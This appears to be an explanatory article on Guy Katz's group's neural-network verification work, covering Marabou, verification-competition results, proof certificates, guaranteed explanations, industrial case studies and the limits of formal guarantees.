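Much of the group's work on neural networks builds on Marabou, which Katz, Barrett and their colleagues released in 2019. It began as a complete rewrite of its predecessor, Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a second version that works quite differently internally.

### Verifying larger networks

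Reluplex repairs one mismatched ReLU at a time, and each repair can cause problems elsewhere. Marabou 2.0 normally uses DeepSoI instead, which adds up the mismatches of all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero. Take a ReLU with input b and output f, where the linear constraints already ensure that f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b. Its mismatch can be measured as min(f, f − b), which is zero exactly when f = max(0, b). If the total reaches zero, the solver has found a counterexample. If it does not, the solver splits on the ReLU that seems to affect the total most. Marabou also tightens bounds layer by layer at every stage of the search.

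The field holds an annual competition, VNN-COMP, in which the organizers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. Marabou came second in 2023 and third of eight in 2024, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. It has not appeared in the rankings since, which listed seven tools in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 13 in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

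So there is no recent direct comparison. The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, with 2,344 out of 2,400 points in the main track. The top eight tools all ran on graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel. Marabou ran on ordinary processors in 2024, so it would probably have been at a disadvantage on the larger networks.

Abstraction deals with size more directly. In his 2020 talk, Katz described replacing a network with a smaller one, built so that any property that holds for the small network also holds for the original. As a toy case, take two inputs between 0 and 1 and the network

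y = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂) + max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂).

We can merge the two ReLUs by taking the larger weight for each input and doubling the result:

y′ = 2 · max(0, 2x₁ − 2x₂).

Since the inputs are never negative, y′ is never smaller than y. The maximum of y′ is 4, which proves, for example, that y never exceeds 5. But suppose the property is that y never exceeds 3.5. The small network violates it at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where y′ = 4, but the original gives only 3 there. The counterexample is spurious, so the verifier must undo some of the merging and try again. Katz, Elboher and Gottschlich added their version of the method to Marabou and reported that it improved Marabou's performance significantly.

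The order of case splits matters too. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, give an example with x₁ between −1 and 1, x₂ between 0 and 1, and

y = −max(0, 2x₁) + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Can y be −0.5 or less? If the verifier splits on the first ReLU, it can dismiss the inactive half immediately: x₁ is at most 0, so the second ReLU is inactive as well and y = 0. If it starts with the second ReLU, the inactive half leaves the first one open and it has to split again. (Swisa and Katz write that both halves leave it open, but in the active half x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, so the first ReLU must be active.)

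Verifiers usually follow one fixed rule for choosing splits. Swisa and Katz instead used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose them. It first imitated the existing rules and then experimented, with a penalty that grew with the share of possible cases it had to explore. Compared with Marabou's built-in rules, it cut average verification time by 5.88 to 56.20 percent. The tests used the small aircraft networks from 2017, so they don't show whether the method makes it feasible to verify larger ones.

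In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save time when answering a series of related questions about a network, such as whether it is robust to changes of 0.1, then 0.05. If a combination of active and inactive ReLUs is impossible in a large region, it is also impossible in every region inside it. Their version of Marabou stores and skips these combinations, which made it up to 1.9 times faster.

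### Checking the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program and may itself be wrong. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) write that ordinary bugs and rounding errors can cause this. After the 2024 competition, Brix and colleagues reported that Marabou had a fault on one set of image networks. Marabou had passed the problem to the commercial solver Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed where the organizers expected counterexamples.

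In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers, and even the winner gave one. The organizers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so a false proof can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

Since 2022, Marabou has been able to produce a proof certificate when it finds that no counterexample exists. This answer needs a certificate because, unlike a counterexample, it is not its own proof. Marabou does this with the Farkas lemma: if a set of linear constraints cannot all hold, one can multiply the equations by suitable numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction.

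Isac and colleagues illustrate this with a small network in which the output f₁ of the first ReLU is also the input b₃ of the third, and the network's output is y = f₂ + 2f₃. Could y be −1 or less? It could not, because the output of a ReLU is never negative. To prove this, the verifier starts from two equations:

f₁ − b₃ = 0 and f₂ + 2f₃ − y = 0.

It multiplies the first by −1 and the second by −2, then adds them:

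−f₁ + b₃ − 2f₂ − 4f₃ + 2y = 0.

Suppose the verifier has already derived that b₃ ≤ 0. Since f₁, f₂ and f₃ are at least 0 and y is at most −1, the left side is at most −2 and cannot equal 0. The second equation alone would be enough here, but a larger network may need a combination of many. The certificate records the multipliers −1 and −2, and a simple checker can redo the sum without any record of how the verifier found them. If the verifier has split the problem into cases, the certificate contains a set of multipliers for each final case, and the checker also confirms that the splits are correct.

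Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and that the certificate grows with it. Isac and colleagues shrink certificates by deleting facts that the proof does not need. In the example, b₃ ≤ 0 is such a fact. With only the weaker bound b₃ ≤ 1, the left side would be at most −1, which is still impossible. The verifier can therefore delete b₃ ≤ 0 and anything derived only to establish it.

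Their best method made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent, but verification took 7 to 20 percent longer. Ladner and colleagues write that a longer-term goal of the competition is to require proofs from every tool. Two of the three papers they cite on the subject are by Katz's group.

### Explanations with guarantees

A verifier can also help explain why a network gave a particular answer. Suppose a network recognizes a handwritten 7. We fix some of the pixels and let the others take any value. If the verifier proves that the answer is always 7, the fixed pixels are a sufficient explanation.

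To find a small explanation, we can start with every pixel fixed and free them one at a time, keeping a pixel free if the proof still succeeds. At the end, none of the pixels still fixed can be freed without the proof failing, although a different and smaller set may exist. An image of 28 by 28 pixels requires 784 runs of the verifier, and each could take exponential time in the worst case. According to Wu and colleagues, researchers have used Marabou to get guaranteed explanations from networks for vision, language and robot navigation.

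Several papers by Bassan and Katz are about how hard it is to compute explanations. The list in CORDIS includes two from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The 2024 paper, with Amir, compares local explanations, which cover a single decision, with global ones, which cover the whole model. A 2025 paper, with Amir and Zehavi, is about ensembles, which combine several models. For ReLU networks, even checking a proposed explanation is a verification problem, so the group also computes explanations on smaller, abstracted networks, as in the 2025 paper with Althoff's group.

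### Aircraft, fires and computing jobs

Elbit's airborne system for detecting wildfires contains two neural networks. In *veriFIRE*, Amir, Freund and colleagues (2022) set out to verify a property they call consistency, which requires that if the system classifies a fire correctly, it continues to do so as the fire becomes more intense. Local robustness would not capture this because it covers only small changes to the input, and a growing fire can change the input a lot.

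The project has since developed a way of turning such requirements into queries for existing verifiers. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) conclude that this method can give industrial systems meaningful guarantees, though they describe the project as still ongoing. Four of the eight authors work at Elbit, which suggests the company takes the method seriously.

In aerospace, the group has worked on classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. This includes work on the runway study with Airbus and on DEM, a method for certifying a classifier's outputs, which is a more modest aim than certifying the whole network.

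Marabou has also found faults in less dangerous systems. Decima is a network that schedules jobs on a cluster of computers. Researchers asked whether a user could get a job done earlier by lying about the resources it needs. They proved that lying would not work for the vast majority of the job profiles they examined, but found some for which it does. In a study of robot navigation, Amir and colleagues looked for infinite loops by checking whether the robot would always return to some state within a certain number of steps.

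Counterexamples can also serve as training data. In *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification*, Spiegelman, Amir and Katz (2025) studied active learning, in which people label only the most useful images. For each labeled image, they used Marabou to find up to ten similar images that the network got wrong, and added these to the training data with the same label. They compared this with FGSM, a fast attack that looks for errors in only one direction from the original image. Marabou's examples were more varied, and the researchers call the contribution of these examples substantially greater, but the gain was small. Averaged over three sets of images, the best method scored 0.679 with Marabou's examples and 0.669 with FGSM's, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures accuracy over the course of training.

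### Back to scenarios

Katz has also returned to the subject of his doctorate. DeepRM, another network that schedules computing jobs, sometimes tries to start a job that does not exist, so its developers added a hand-written rule to override it. In *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*, Katz (2020) proposed writing such rules as scenarios. The network becomes one scenario, which requests its possible outputs as events, and other scenarios can block some of them. The engine then picks the highest-scoring output that is not blocked.

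More recently, Berzack and Katz had language models write the scenarios. Their example was Connect4, in which two players drop discs into a vertical grid and try to get four in a row. The researchers described one rule or strategy at a time, the model wrote a scenario for it, and they reviewed the code. They then ran a model checker to find games the program would lose, and asked the language model for a fix.

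In one such game, the opponent had three discs in a diagonal with both ends open. The language model did not identify the problem, but wrote a suitable scenario once the researchers had explained it. It was more inventive on another occasion, when some scenarios blocked risky moves even if those moves would have won the game. It suggested giving requests and blocks priorities, so that an important request could override a weaker block.

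The finished program beat three other Connect4 programs. It won all ten games against one and a single game against each of the other two, which always play the same way. It moved first every time, which is an advantage because the first player can always win with perfect play. The full game was too large for the model checker, but Berzack and Katz proved that their program always wins after six particular sequences of opening moves, though it can still lose other games.

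### What Katz says about safety

In these papers, Katz treats safety mainly as a question of whether a particular system does what its engineers want. He argues against relying on tests partly because the number of possible inputs is infinite. He also wrote in 2020 that nobody fully understands how a network makes its decisions, so good results on some inputs give little reason to trust it on others. He pointed to image networks that seemed to perform spectacularly until researchers slightly changed the pictures.

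Katz wrote that verification methods were "currently of limited scalability" and did not show engineers how to correct a fault once it was found. Yissum, the Hebrew University's technology-transfer company, makes a stronger claim, advertising that his methods ensure that unusual cases "won't cause the software to fail".

Katz thinks people should use language models for programming but check the results by other means. In *On Augmenting Scenario-Based Modeling with Generative AI*, Harel, Katz and colleagues (2024) expect engineers to become dependent on chatbots, whose mistakes could then end up in finished systems. They recommend testing and model checking outside the chatbot. If a check fails, they recommend revising the prompt instead of the code, so that the written requirements still match the program. Berzack and Katz also recommend asking for one scenario at a time, because the models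 they used did badly with larger requests.

That last piece of advice may already be dated. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the coding tool Claude Code to build Vibecheck, a complete verifier, in two months. It came second in the 2026 verification competition, and the organizers recorded no wrong answers from it. Its success does fit Katz's more general advice, since the competition provided the kind of outside check he recommends.

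The main objection to his approach is that proofs cover only small networks and only properties that someone can write down. Katz concedes much of this, and admitted the limit on size when he described VeriDeL. The aircraft networks have about 13,000 parameters each and the largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million, but large language models have billions. His answer is partly to keep making verifiers faster and partly to use override rules. These rules treat the network as a black box, so they work on networks of any size, but they guard only against faults that someone has thought of.

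Katz and ten others address the second half of the objection in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025). They argue that researchers have concentrated on faster algorithms and neglected the languages in which people state properties. In VNN-LIB, the standard format at the time, stating local robustness for one image took a couple of thousand lines, though it takes one line of mathematics. The format could not describe a property of two networks at once, and it had no formally defined meaning, so users could not be sure they had written what they intended.

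They also warn that a proof may not apply to the program people run. Verifiers often reason about exact real numbers, while the working network uses rounded ones. The network is also usually part of a larger system, and someone has to translate a requirement about aircraft or pedestrians into one about the network's inputs and outputs.

Better languages can solve some of these problems. A new version of VNN-LIB, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and can describe several networks, and every benchmark in the main track of that year's competition was available in it. It is harder to say which inputs a property should cover. Engineers care about the images that a car's camera might really record, but usually nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example, which leaves out any real image not close to one.
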